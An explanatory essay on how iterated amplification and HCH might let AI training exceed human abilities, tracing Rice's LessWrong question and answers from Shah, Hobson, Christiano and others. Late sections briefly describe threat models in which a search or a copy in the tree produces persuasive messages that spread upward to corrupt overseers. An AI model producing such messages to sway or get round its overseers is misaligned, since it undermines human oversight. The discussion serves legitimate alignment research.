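# Issa Rice's question: how could iterated amplification exceed human abilities?

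## The training scheme and the three questions Rice asked

Iterated amplification, usually abbreviated IDA (for iterated distillation and amplification), is a method for training AI systems proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A person trains a model to do a task the way they would do it themselves. They then work with many copies of that model to produce better work than they could alone. A new model learns from that work, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that this produces systems that are far more capable than people and still try to do what people want. Christiano and Amodei, presenting the method for OpenAI, say it is meant for tasks that humans can neither perform nor judge directly, so human supervision has to be indirect.

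On 2 May 2020 Issa Rice asked on LessWrong, a forum where AI alignment is often debated, how iterated amplification could exceed human abilities. The method begins with a model that imitates a human, and Christiano had said that this first model need not match the human overall. Yet the last model is supposed to be better than humans in almost every way, because it has to compete with powerful AI that other people might build with less care. The process therefore has to produce abilities the first model lacked, and Rice could not tell from the published explanations where they come from.

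### How the scheme works

One of those explanations was a guest post that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2018 to summarise Christiano's proposal. She starts from a trade-off between ability and safety. Suppose a developer wants a superhuman personal assistant. The developer could reward a learner according to how satisfied the client is with the eventual results, without specifying how to achieve them. This training can discover strategies that no human would think of. But nobody can write down everything the client cares about, so the learner ends up pursuing a stand-in for the real goal, and even a stand-in that is almost right could lead to disaster if the learner pursues it hard enough. The developer could instead train the learner to copy a human assistant. This is safer because a copy stays roughly within the range of known human behaviour, but it also limits the learner's ability. Iterated amplification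 is an attempt to keep the safety of copying without that limit.

In the first step, a human (H) trains a model (A[0]) by imitation or some similarly narrow technique. A[0] follows English instructions, writes emails and draws up meeting schedules as H would. It has no skill that H lacks, but it is much faster, and H can run many copies at once.

H then divides the work among the copies. One looks for the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another decides what to order for lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. Cotra compares this to a chief executive who gets far more done with a large staff than alone. This step, in which a human and several copies of the current model form a combined system, is called amplification. The system, which Cotra writes as Amplify(H, A[0]), makes better decisions than A[0] does by itself but takes more time and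 computation.

Distillation comes next. It means training one fast model to reproduce the answers of the slow combined system, and the result is A[1]. H now takes on copies of A[1] as helpers, the new team provides the training data for A[2], and so on. Each round has the same form:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Cotra's pseudocode begins with a randomly initialised model, which puzzled at least one reader because such a model couldn't help H. Another reader suggested that H ignores the helpers in the first round and does the task alone. In that case, Amplify(H, A) is just H, and the first round reduces to Distill(H), which is how Rice writes the first-stage agent. H is the same human in every round, and only the helpers improve. Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that learned from its own searches.

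She hopes that the team stays loyal to the client because each helper acts as a human assistant would. That requires amplification and distillation to preserve alignment, and at least some human experts to be able to keep extending their abilities this way indefinitely. In a comment on Chi Nguyen's 2020 explainer, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano wrote that the method is meant to prevent catastrophic actions that an AI takes on purpose, but not really to prevent catastrophic mistakes.

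Discussions of how far the cycle can go rely partly on HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is an idealised tree in which a human answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of the same human, who may do likewise without limit. Beth Barnes, interviewed on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), introduced it as one model of a good answer, namely the answer a human would give with more thought and resources. Nobody could run the full tree, and the standard versions of iterated amplification try to approximate it with trained models.

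According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people can divide hard thinking into small pieces, each of which someone can do while seeing little of the whole. If this is true, many people who each work briefly can together complete a long chain of reasoning that no one person has time for.

### The correction about the first stage

Cotra's post assumed that A[0] could reach "nearly human-level capabilities", and she acknowledged that this would require much more powerful imitation learning than existed at the time. If the assumption holds, the later gains are not very mysterious. A dozen fast copies of A[0] working under H's direction should outperform H alone on many tasks, and the next model learns from that group.

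Vladimir Slepnev argued that this has an awkward consequence, in a discussion under a post called "Paul's research agenda FAQ". If the first assistants are about as good as people, even at answering questions about their own thoughts, then training them is close to uploading (copying a human mind onto a computer). A trusted team of uploads running at high speed could stop dangerous AI from arising and work out what to do next, so Slepnev saw little use for the later rounds.

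Christiano answered that the scheme needs only techniques developers already had, namely reinforcement learning, perhaps mixed with imitation, rather than anything like uploading. "There is no requirement about the first stage assistant being human-level," he wrote. He expected the early assistants to be better than humans in some respects and worse in others, as existing AI systems were.

Slepnev then quoted Cotra's line about a fast agent that "behaves as H would have behaved". Christiano called the wording "wrong/sloppy", though he added in her defence that people often describe an imitation learner as doing what the expert would do without meaning a perfect copy. On his reading, H is a rough upper bound on the agent's intelligence. Slepnev objected that an agent that kept the important parts of what H values would have to be human-like anyway, because human values are so complex. Christiano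 replied that the agent would try to help H get what H wants without itself containing most of H's values.

He also said he would probably correct Cotra's description. A later comment under her post points out that neither the original nor the republished version had changed, and calls the statements about a near-human first stage misleading. The comment is almost certainly Rice's, since he mentions in his May 2020 question that he had already written about Christiano's clarification.

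The easy explanation of the later gains fails if the first model isn't near human level. If A[0] is much worse than H at judging whether an argument is sound, fifty copies of A[0] are no obvious help, and H still has to do the judging. Training on H's own examples also left the first model short of H in some respects, so why should training on a *more* capable system's examples bring a later model up to H's level and past it? Rice raised almost the same point in *My understanding of how IDA works*, undated notes on his personal wiki, Issawiki, where he asked why the amplified system's examples should teach a model things that human examples could not.

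His post on LessWrong broke the puzzle into three questions:

1. If the first stage is not human-level, at which stage does the system match humans in almost every way?
2. What exactly prevents the first stage from doing so?
3. When a later stage does match humans, how has it escaped that limitation?

The answers depend on one another. Unless somebody can name the limitation, nobody can tell whether another round of amplification would remove it, or how many rounds it would take.

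### An answer from scarce demonstrations

Rice took a tentative answer from *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019), which proposes three research projects and opens with a more formal account of the method than Cotra's. According to the document, the method suits tasks where the aim is to outperform humans or solve hard instances, where humans understand the task in outline and can do the easy instances, and where they cannot feasibly demonstrate or reward superhuman performance. A footnote to the last condition specifies that people cannot provide *large numbers* of demonstrations, or reward signals dense enough for ordinary methods to work well. A demonstration here is a worked answer, or a worked example of splitting up a question, that a model learns to imitate.

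The account sorts tasks by difficulty. T0 holds the easiest tasks, T1 holds tasks that are harder for humans, and so on up to TN, and the full set is T = T0 ∪ T1 ∪ … ∪ TN. Humans supply solutions to the tasks in T0. They also demonstrate how to split a task in Tn into finitely many tasks in Tn−1 and how to combine the answers. Evans and colleagues compare these two kinds of training data to the base case and the recursive step of a recursive algorithm, which reduces a problem to smaller versions of itself until it can answer them directly.

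They illustrate the idea with multiplication, in a thought experiment they had not implemented. A model M already knows how to add. It learns a base case of single-digit products and multiplication by ten, and it learns from demonstrations how to break larger products into smaller ones. In the amplification step, M splits 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, answers both from the base case, and adds 80 and 56 to get 136. In the distillation step, M trains on that result until it can answer 8 × 17 in a single call, without splitting it. Products that M can now do directly become the pieces of larger ones, so M can eventually solve 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19.

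Distilling after each level reduces the computation needed. If every task splits in two, M needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, base-case answers to solve a task in T10 by breaking it all the way down, but only two answers if it can already solve the tasks in T9 directly. Once M has learned the base case and how to split tasks, it divides each task, solves the pieces, combines the answers and learns from the result without human involvement. If training works perfectly at every level, M can eventually solve any task in T with one call. Evans and colleagues add that this rests on the "strong assumption" that humans can decompose the tasks at every level.

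Rice inferred from this that the number of demonstrations a human can supply limits the first stage. A person can answer enough very simple questions to train a model on them, but answering enough questions from, say, T100 would take far too long. The amplified system is automatic, so once humans have supplied plenty of easy examples, it can produce as many hard ones as distillation needs. The system reaches human level at the smallest *n* for which T0 ∪ … ∪ Tn contains almost everything a human can do. Rice admitted that this part was vague. It defines the stage but gives no way to estimate it.

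The footnote about large numbers of demonstrations supports his reading. But in his wiki notes he raises doubts about the account itself. Learning to split hard tasks might also take too many human examples, so there would be a shortage of example decompositions instead of example answers. The pieces also might not be easier than the original problem. He wrote that, by default, he would expect one piece to contain nearly all of the difficulty and be as hard as the original problem.

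The notes also show that the answer explains little about *exceeding* humans. Rice took the hardest class, TN, to consist of tasks that humans can already solve, given time. A shortage of examples would then explain why nobody trains on human solutions to those tasks, and why an indirect method could match humans. For the method to exceed them, humans have to demonstrate how to split problems that they could not solve themselves. Whether they can do that is a question about factored cognition, which more training data does not settle.

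### The human who stays in the loop

Rice's larger worry was that his answer did not fit what Cotra and Christiano had written. In Cotra's post, and in the 2018 paper where Christiano and colleagues set out the method, the amplified system is a human working with copies of the model, and the human breaks up the tasks. Christiano and colleagues also train a model to imitate the human's part, but their basic description is of the human and the copies together. Humans are slow, so if a person has to take part in every example, amplification looks like a poor way to produce examples in bulk, unless someone can show that the delay does not matter. Stuart Armstrong had read Cotra's scheme the same way two years earlier in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), remarking that a human is present in every round.

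The difference is partly one of presentation. To keep the exposition simple, Evans and colleagues have M learn all its decompositions before the rounds begin. In practice, humans would still be supplying base cases and decompositions while M was learning to solve harder tasks. Rice's notes sketch a gradual handover that would fit either description. A human called Hugh at first rates all the actions himself, then rates them with the help of assistants, until the assistants are better than he is at both splitting and answering questions. From then on, Hugh is mostly obsolete as a source of training data, and a team of models does the work, with another model at the top of the tree. Rice thought that something like this had to happen for the method to stay competitive, and that many explanations obscured this by leaving Hugh in charge throughout. Nguyen also expected a handover. In a footnote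 that Rice later quoted in a comment, Nguyen wrote that the AI system would at some point carry out amplification and distillation on its own, because its developers would otherwise fall behind.

A handover would address the human's slowness but not the other mismatch, which concerns what amplification is for. Cotra's post and the 2018 paper seemed to Rice to describe a system that could demonstrate *harder* tasks, which the human could not do unaided. But he took Evans and colleagues to mean that the amplified system is valuable because it supplies *more* demonstrations. On that reading, he no longer had a clear answer to any of his three questions. He also asked in his notes why Christiano and Cotra explained the method the way they did if the number of examples really was the obstacle.

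## Rohin Shah's answer: more thinking time gives better training data

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, answered Rice with a version of iterated amplification that involves no machine learning. He ignored computing costs, left out distillation and took a particular human as the first agent. Each amplification step doubles the agent's thinking time. With Shah as the human, A₀(Rohin) is a system that sends him a question and returns the answer he gives after thinking for a day. Aₜ(Rohin) returns the answer he would give if he had 2ᵗ days.

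Shah also proposed replacing "human-level" with "Issa-level", meaning that the agent can answer questions as well as Rice could in a day. "Human-level" covers many abilities and many people, so it is hard to say when an agent has reached it. "Issa-level" compares the agent with one person, and the agent may reach it on some questions but not others.

### The three questions in the simplified model

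The first stage, A₀(Rohin), does better than Rice on questions about Berkeley culture and worse on questions about Wikipedia culture simply because the two know different things. Shah presumed that they were also good at learning different things, so they would have performed differently even with the same information.

A later stage avoids the limitation because Shah could answer questions about Wikipedia culture given enough time and effort, though he would need much longer than Rice. On when he would catch up, Shah wrote "idk, but eventually it's possible", and offered t = 13 as an upper bound one might hope for. That is 2¹³ = 8,192 days, or about 22 years, which he reckoned was roughly as long as Rice had been alive. If Rice had learned everything he knew in that time, Shah could presumably learn enough of it to answer one question. The first seven doublings give Shah only 128 days, but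 the thirteenth alone adds 11 years.

The model can continue past t = 13. At t = 14, Shah has almost 45 years for each question and should start to do better than Rice even on Wikipedia. So the model allows for exceeding a person's abilities as well as matching them, provided that more time keeps helping.

Shah thought the real scheme worked in basically the same way. A neural network trained by distillation will probably match humans better at some skills than at others, because its abilities depend on its architecture, training process and data. For example, evolution may have selected humans strongly for social reasoning. If social situations don't make up a correspondingly large share of the training data, the first-stage agent will be worse than humans at handling them. Shah treated the amount of data as one of several causes, whereas Rice had looked for a single limitation and settled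 on the number of demonstrations.

The agent gets past these weak spots by thinking for longer. Shah hoped that, with enough time or computation, it could explicitly work through the reasoning behind human performance, even where humans rely on intuition. An agent with poor social instincts might still work out, slowly, that a remark would offend somebody. Distillation is then meant to make the agent faster without changing anything else, though Shah expected it to lose some ability in practice. He suggested picturing the first agent as a perfect, very slow reasoner, but added that he wouldn't claim this of the method.

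Shah acknowledged that two of these replies depend on factored cognition. In the simplified model, one person thinks for 22 years, whereas in the real scheme many copies each do a small piece of the reasoning. The prediction that the system eventually matches humans, and the explanation of how it does so, therefore hold only if people can divide the reasoning into pieces. Donald Hobson, who also answered Rice, was much less confident that many thinkers working briefly could replace one working for a long time.

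### Why not watch Rice for longer?

Rice accepted all of this except the remark about distillation, which he called the crux of his confusion. He had no doubt that 2¹³ Rohins, or one Rohin thinking for 2¹³ days, could answer any question that Rice could answer in a day. But distillation adds a robot that learns to answer those questions by observing the 2¹³ Rohins for long enough. Rice asked why a robot that can do this couldn't learn the same thing by observing Rice himself for long enough.

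Shah replied, "You could do this, but it's expensive." He described a trade-off between generating better training data, by amplifying the agent that produces it, and making the distilled model more accurate, by using more data and other machine-learning tricks. More data alone would eventually get the robot to Issa-level, but alternating between the two approaches would be much more efficient.

In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Nguyen describes amplification as raising an agent's ability from X to X + a, and distillation as lowering it to X + a − d. A round is worth doing only if a is larger than d. A robot that watches Rice ends up somewhat worse than him, and more data can at best make it his equal. A robot that watches 2¹³ Rohins also ends up worse than they are collectively, but they are so much more capable than Rice that it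 can fall well short of them and still outperform him.

Shah did not spell this out, but it seems the best case for his answer. His concession that the robot could simply watch Rice applies to *matching* a human. To exceed one, the robot generally needs a better teacher. A model that could not fully copy H might also later surpass H this way, because it doesn't need to copy any teacher perfectly as long as the teachers improve faster than distillation loses ability.

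Later work on language models partly supports Shah's point about computation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared "student" models, which learned from a teacher model's predictions, with models that learned from ordinary text, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. With enough data or computation, distillation produced no better predictions than ordinary training. Below a threshold that depended on the student's size, distillation needed less computation, as long as the teacher already existed or had other uses. Iterated amplification meets this condition, since the developer builds each teacher partly from the current model.

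The same experiments also give reason to be cautious about d. Busbridge and colleagues found that a stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could not match what the teacher did. In other cases the student outperformed its teacher, so a teacher's ability does not strictly limit its student's. None of the teachers was an amplified system, and text was plentiful, so the results don't show how many human answers Rice's robot would need.

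### Better data or more data

Rice was not satisfied with the word "better". He thought Shah's first option should have been something like "generating large amounts of non-ground-truth data", where ground truth means answers from the original human. On his reading, amplification gives the developer *more* data, though it does not come from the human. He also asked whether the extra data in Shah's second option would come from the original human, and Shah confirmed that it would.

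Shah said that by "ground truth" he had meant only the data the agent trains on, and that Rice could ignore the phrase. But he insisted that the data had to be better. The point of amplification is that Amplify(M) is more competent than M. For example, it writes better speeches or has a higher chess rating, because it is supposed to approximate M thinking for longer. On this account, a million more examples of M's usual quality could not replace better data.

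Rice then said his main remaining confusion was pedagogical rather than technical. He asked why Cotra's post and the 2018 paper did not emphasise efficiency if it was the reason for not imitating humans directly. Cotra had even called the cost of training "a more open question", which made efficiency sound unimportant to Rice.

Shah replied that Christiano often discussed the subject, in posts such as *An unaligned benchmark* and *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, but that the posts were scattered and the point was easy to miss. He suspected Christiano would say that the method could plausibly compete with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward function. The extra human effort could be a small fraction of the total cost if semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which people judge only some of the model's attempts, worked well. But developers might train AI in a completely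 different way, such as with GPT-2-style language models, and Shah found it very hard to predict how iterated amplification would compare. Christiano commented on Nguyen's explainer that the rounds should run in parallel with ordinary training, so they take exactly as long as that training does.

### The human predictor

Rice found *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) hard to reconcile with his own account, but the paper contains an answer to part of his puzzle, which neither he nor Shah mentioned. Its method trains a second model, the human predictor H', to do the human H's part, so H does not have to work through every training example.

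Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with the help of the current model X, and the system records each subquestion, each of X's replies and H's final answer.
2. H' learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H' takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns from the answers that H' and X have produced together.

H cannot leave after the first day, because X's replies change as X improves, and H' has to keep learning how H would respond to them. But most of the training data comes from a system with no human in it, which removes much of the conflict Rice saw between a human-led amplified system and an automatic one. The human's slowness limits the number of *splitting* examples H' can learn from, but has little effect on the number of answers X can learn from.

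The remaining doubt, which Rice recorded on Issawiki, is that learning to split questions might itself take too many examples. Christiano and colleagues expected H' to need much less data than a model that solves whole tasks, because H' only has to choose subquestions and combine the replies. They tested this on five toy problems. A hand-coded algorithm that could split each problem stood in for the human, and the problems grew from size 8 to size 64 as X improved. The table shows how many times they called the algorithm during training.

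| Task | What X has to find | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable, given a list of definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which tree in a forest contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
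| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples, at least four hundred times as many as the largest figure in the table. But training with amplification took modestly more steps than supervised learning and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce the answers before X could learn from them. Shah's word "expensive" therefore fits these results if it refers to the expert's effort, but not if it refers to computing time.

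Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for tasks that an expert can split but cannot solve, so there are no correct answers to train on. They did not expect it to be faster than training on correct answers. The same point probably also answers Rice's pedagogical complaint. The paper does say that the cost of tens of millions of examples would be prohibitive if an expert had to supply them. But its opening pages are about tasks that no human can perform or judge, such as making economic policy. Cost is irrelevant for these tasks because humans cannot supply any examples.

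Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, which used an algorithm in place of the human, could not test whether people can split up the real tasks that matter or whether a model could learn the messy ways people might do it. The algorithm always had a suitable method for its problem, and a computer could check the answer to every problem. Realistic tasks would probably require many more examples, and H' might have to be a high-quality language model.

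They still expected learning to split tasks to take much less work than learning to solve them, because they thought splitting a task with X's help was strictly easier than solving it without that help. That is reasonable when somebody already knows a good way to split the task, but it doesn't establish how often somebody will.

### One permutation, worked through

The first task in the table shows how the dispute over better and more data plays out in practice. A permutation is a fixed way of shuffling a set of items. The model sees a shuffle σ of 64 items and has to say where an item x ends up after k repetitions, written σᵏ(x), for k from 2 to 63. The expert can look up the result of a single shuffle, σ(x), and always gets the correct answer. For anything harder it halves the number of repetitions:

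σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

For example, since 37 = 2 × 18 + 1, the expert can find σ³⁷(x) by asking X for y = σ¹⁸(x), then for z = σ¹⁸(y), and finally looking up σ(z). If X can't answer questions about σ¹⁸ yet, each one has to be split into two questions about σ⁹, each of those into two about σ⁴ and a lookup, and so on. The full calculation then takes 37 lookups, so splitting alone saves nothing over repeating the shuffle 37 times.

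Once X can answer questions about σ¹⁸ in one step, σ³⁷(x) takes only two subquestions and one lookup. X then trains on this result and many others like it until it can answer σ³⁷(x) in one step too. Because X learns from the final answer, it may find a completely different method that doesn't go through σ¹⁸.

The answers become harder as training proceeds. At first the expert can manage only two or three repetitions without X's help. Once X has learned those, the two together can handle 4 to 7 repetitions, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. Christiano and colleagues found that X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from, as expected of an imitator. The amplified system could therefore give X answers that X could not yet reliably produce, which is what Shah meant by better data.

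The training data also contains far more answers than the expert could have supplied. A single shuffle allows 64 × 62 = 3,968 questions, and training keeps drawing new random shuffles. The 7,000 calls to the algorithm would not have covered every question about even two shuffles. Each training run used at least 100,000 batches of 50 shuffles, with up to 128 questions about each shuffle, and X saw each question and answer about ten times. By rough arithmetic, H' and X together must have produced tens of millions of answers.

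Rice and Shah therefore each described a real feature of the training answers. Rice's "non-ground-truth data" is a fair name for them, since H' and X produced them without access to the correct ones, and some were wrong. Supervised learning was slightly faster because it used correct answers. Still, the answers from H' and X were better than anything X could have produced alone. For 37 repetitions, they were also the only answers available, because the expert could not get that far without X.

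In his notes on Issawiki, Rice also wondered whether distillation might modify the previous agent instead of training a new one from scratch. Christiano and colleagues' experiment does this by training a single X throughout, so X retains what it has learned about σ¹⁸ when it starts on σ³⁷.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) later found a similar climb from easy problems to hard ones. Models moved gradually to harder arithmetic and maze problems by training on their own answers, without anybody supplying correct answers to the hard ones. Arithmetic and mazes are about as clearly defined as permutations, so this result is also stronger evidence that the climb is possible than that it would work on the tasks people care most about.

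### What Rice took from the exchange

In August 2020 Rice returned to the subject in a comment on Nguyen's explainer. Nguyen had written that amplification scales up capabilities, while "the distillation just makes things faster and more efficient". Rice objected that, as he understood from his conversation with Shah, amplification is also meant to save computation, since otherwise developers could just try to imitate humans. Distillation learns faster from the amplified system's data than from the unamplified system's, so both steps seemed to him aimed at efficiency.

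Rice's comment keeps Shah's point about resources but leaves out the point Shah had insisted on, that the amplified system produces better data. Rice also describes the saving as one of computation, whereas the 2018 experiments used more computation and needed fewer expert examples. He wrote the comment partly to check his understanding, calling this one of the most confusing things about the method and saying he was still not sure he fully understood it. Nobody replied, though he did get an answer to another comment on the same post, about whether people could still correct an AI system once other AI systems were overseeing it.

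## Donald Hobson's answer: a tree of helpers may have a ceiling

Donald Hobson answered only the second of Rice's three questions, about what holds the first stage back. His example was proving Fermat's Last Theorem. This is arguably a human-level task, since humans have done it, but it took some very smart people a long time. If a model needs 10,000 examples to learn from, it can't learn from human proofs like that one, because nobody can supply that many.

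The developer therefore starts with something easier, perhaps exam questions. The resulting system answers exam questions instantly but can't prove the theorem. The developer then moves on to problems that a reasonably smart person, given an hour and access to this system, could break down into exam questions, and repeats the process for a few more rounds. Up to this point, Hobson agreed with Rice that worked examples of hard tasks are scarce and that amplification can produce more of them.

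He then imagined a case in which scarcity is no obstacle because somebody can upload minds and has huge computing power and no ethical concerns. They could skip the training and arrange copies of one person in a tree, passing questions down and answers back up, with no copy experiencing more than one subjective hour. This is HCH with a time limit. Hobson would be "rather surprised" if a tree of people with median mathematical ability produced a valid proof of the theorem. If it did, he would expect the proof to be a surprisingly easy one that everybody had missed. He concluded that there was "no way" for iterated amplification to compete with unaligned AI while remaining aligned, and that the real question was what else it might be useful for.

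The tree would have enough working hours. Andrew Wiles, who proved the theorem in the 1990s, spent about seven years on it, or roughly 20,000 hours at eight hours a day. If each copy asks two subquestions, a tree with 15 levels contains 32,767 copies working an hour each, which is more time than Wiles spent. But Wiles could spend months learning a theory and draw on it years later. In the tree, whatever a copy learns in its hour is lost unless it goes into its answer.

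Hobson's conclusion about competing with unaligned AI goes well beyond this example, and one commenter asked how he knew it. According to William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Christiano wanted an agent as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm, and did not claim that it could directly solve every problem a human can. On this reading, failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem would count against the method only if the unaligned algorithm could prove it.

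### Choosing a better human

Another commenter shared Hobson's doubts about the median human but noted that developers could pick an excellent one and train them for the role. This commenter said Christiano had argued that HCH built from some people might have no upper limit on its abilities, even if HCH built from others did. That suggests a universality threshold, a level of ability above which a reasoner could delegate to copies of itself and eventually solve any problem that a more intelligent system could.

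Hobson replied, in what he called "blatant speculation", that he would still be surprised if a tree of Euclids, each working for a few hours, proved the theorem. Some areas of modern mathematics build concepts on other concepts, and in some of them just reading the definitions would take up each Euclid's few hours. If large and interesting branches of mathematics remain unexplored, today's mathematicians are in Euclid's position with respect to those branches.

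Hobson accepted that the size of the tree matters. A large enough tree could go through every possible formal proof and have copies check each line. But he thought this would sacrifice alignment, because a search through all possible texts would find not only valid proofs but also messages that persuade a copy to pass them up the tree.

He also thought an absolute threshold was unlikely to lie between the median human and an unusually smart one, since the gap between them is small in absolute terms. The commenter's position does seem to need a threshold in that gap, because the commenter conceded that the median human would probably fail. In computing, a small addition to a very simple machine can let it run any program, given enough time and memory. Reasoning might have a similar threshold, but the comparison gives no reason to expect it within the human range.

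### A textbook by people who don't know calculus

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) describes a problem very like Hobson's. The post treats amplification as turning one policy (a rule for producing outputs from inputs) into a better one. For example, suppose a policy A can't answer whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water. But A can answer how to measure solubility, how much salt a litre of water dissolves (360 grams), and how much sugar it dissolves (2 kilograms). A person who asks A these three questions can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

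How far repeated amplification can go depends on which policies are *reachable*. Policy C is reachable from policy A if a chain of policies leads from A to C and each is no better than the amplified version of the one before. An *obstruction* divides the policies into a lower and a higher group such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never produces one as good as any in the higher group. Hobson's ceiling would be an obstruction. Under some simple assumptions, endless amplification settles on a policy very similar to HCH, so anything that policy can't do is out of reach.

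Christiano asked how people who have one day each, and have never encountered calculus, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps nothing they could read would teach any of them the theory in a day, in which case they would have to write correct explanations of something none of them understood. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem." He thought the most interesting obstruction was concepts slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand, and that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly failed to address it.

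He was optimistic because he thought amplification was easier in two ways than building a good AI from scratch. It starts from a policy only slightly weaker than the one it has to produce, and it can spend a day improving on a policy that takes a second to run. Both are real advantages, but they don't show that any human is above a universality threshold.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, of the non-profit Ought, suggested that people in the tree could first ask which approach to take to a problem, spending as much effort as they liked on that question, and then ask other copies to carry it out. He pointed out that such a tree can run any algorithm, so if it fails, it's because people couldn't find the right algorithm by combining short tasks. A copy of Euclid could follow rules for manipulating modern mathematical symbols without understanding them, but somebody would have to work out which manipulations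 were worth making. Stuhlmüller thought problems from halfway through a mathematics textbook would be particularly hard, because readers normally build up concepts over many easier exercises before reaching them. He wasn't sure how to replace that process.

### Many short thinkers or one long one

Shah's doubling model gives one person more time, whereas Hobson's tree gives many copies an hour each. In a later LessWrong discussion, Shah acknowledged that he had been "speaking pretty loosely" in describing iterated amplification in terms of extra time. He found it easier to consider first what a person could do with more time to think, and then whether HCH would provide the same benefits. The argument required that a large team of non-expert copies could be as capable as an expert.

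Cotra used the example of choosing where to buy a house. One person could investigate hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and compare their safety, prices and walkability. An army of clones could each investigate one feature of one neighbourhood and pass their judgements up to clones who compared the neighbourhoods. This works because a clone can assess safety without knowing much about prices. As another participant observed, the approach assumes that the problem can be split.

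Steven Byrnes described engineering work where this assumption fails. A team of ten could design a better device than any member could alone, but only because they kept explaining things to one another until their understanding overlapped heavily. He expected a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, to fail completely. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which someone who had seen only the laser would be unlikely to suggest.

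John Wentworth made a broader case in 2022, in a post he described as deliberately one-sided. He called HCH an "infinite bureaucracy" and argued that companies have every incentive to divide mental work well, yet do it badly. A business owner who knows contract law will usually write a better contract than a business owner and a lawyer working together. At technology companies, he had seen product designers who could program do far better than designers working with engineers. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work successfully, and he was more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But an alignment method based on splitting problems has to work for nearly all of them, because a single piece that nobody can split may ruin the result.

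Wei Dai, although sceptical of HCH himself, questioned whether human organisations were good evidence. Economists generally explain inefficiency in organisations by assuming that people have different interests, whereas the copies in HCH share goals and don't need to be paid. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side. He also worried that ideas could spread up the tree because they were catchy. A copy near the bottom might ignore its task and send back an urgent message for the person at the top, and other copies might pass it on. The same could happen in Hobson's brute-force search.

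Shah thought copies would do better than ordinary colleagues partly because they could develop one sophisticated way of working together and reuse it throughout the tree, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to every employee. Shah and Dai gave good reasons to expect less office politics and easier coordination, but neither would help somebody learn calculus in an hour, so Christiano's textbook problem remains.

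### Which tree the arguments concern

In September 2019, Rice had asked on LessWrong how the various recursive approaches to alignment differed. One respondent distinguished two forms of HCH. In *weak HCH*, each human can delegate to other agents. In *strong HCH*, humans can also hold conversations with their helpers and include pointers to other agents in their messages. The respondent defined factored cognition as the hypothesis that strong HCH can solve arbitrary tasks. Iterated amplification approximates these ideals by training a model to behave like a tree of limited depth and gradually increasing the depth.

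Hobson's tree, which only passes questions down and answers up, is closest to weak HCH. Strong HCH would help his Euclids somewhat. Ought's version also allowed pointers to documents, so a copy could direct others to a long list of definitions without reading it all, and helpers could explain the parts it needed. This wouldn't be enough if someone had to understand several layers of concepts at once to see what to do next.

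Iterated amplification may have another advantage because its helpers are trained models, which might learn concepts during training that no copy could learn in an hour, just as the model in the permutation experiment could find its own method. But the amplified system first has to produce good answers for the model to learn from, so if the tree can't explain relativity, we can't expect distillation to produce a model that can.

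Saunders also distinguished overseers by how much they see. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to examine any input. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set, which developers could try to check for anything that might mislead or corrupt the overseer. Christiano had speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. These sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. With so few possible inputs, a table of the human's responses could in principle replace the human.

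Smaller inputs make it harder for a persuasive message to spread, but also harder to convey complicated ideas. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this kind of trade-off in general. He thought Christiano's answers to particular objections made other difficulties worse, and he could not see any "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works".

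### Tests with people

Ought tested whether people could solve problems by working in short shifts. Each problem came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming. The first person worked on it for a few minutes and wrote notes in a shared document, the next continued from the notes, and so on. According to a participant whose account Wentworth passed on, people spent most of their time trying to catch up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in one shift. Wentworth wrote that Ought's own report basically matched this account.

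Shah had predicted much of this before anybody played. He estimated that one of the harder problems would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 250 person-hours, the equivalent of 1,500 people working for ten minutes each. For an easier problem, he thought the fifth person might ignore the first four and find the answer. He would have been much more optimistic with 30-minute shifts.

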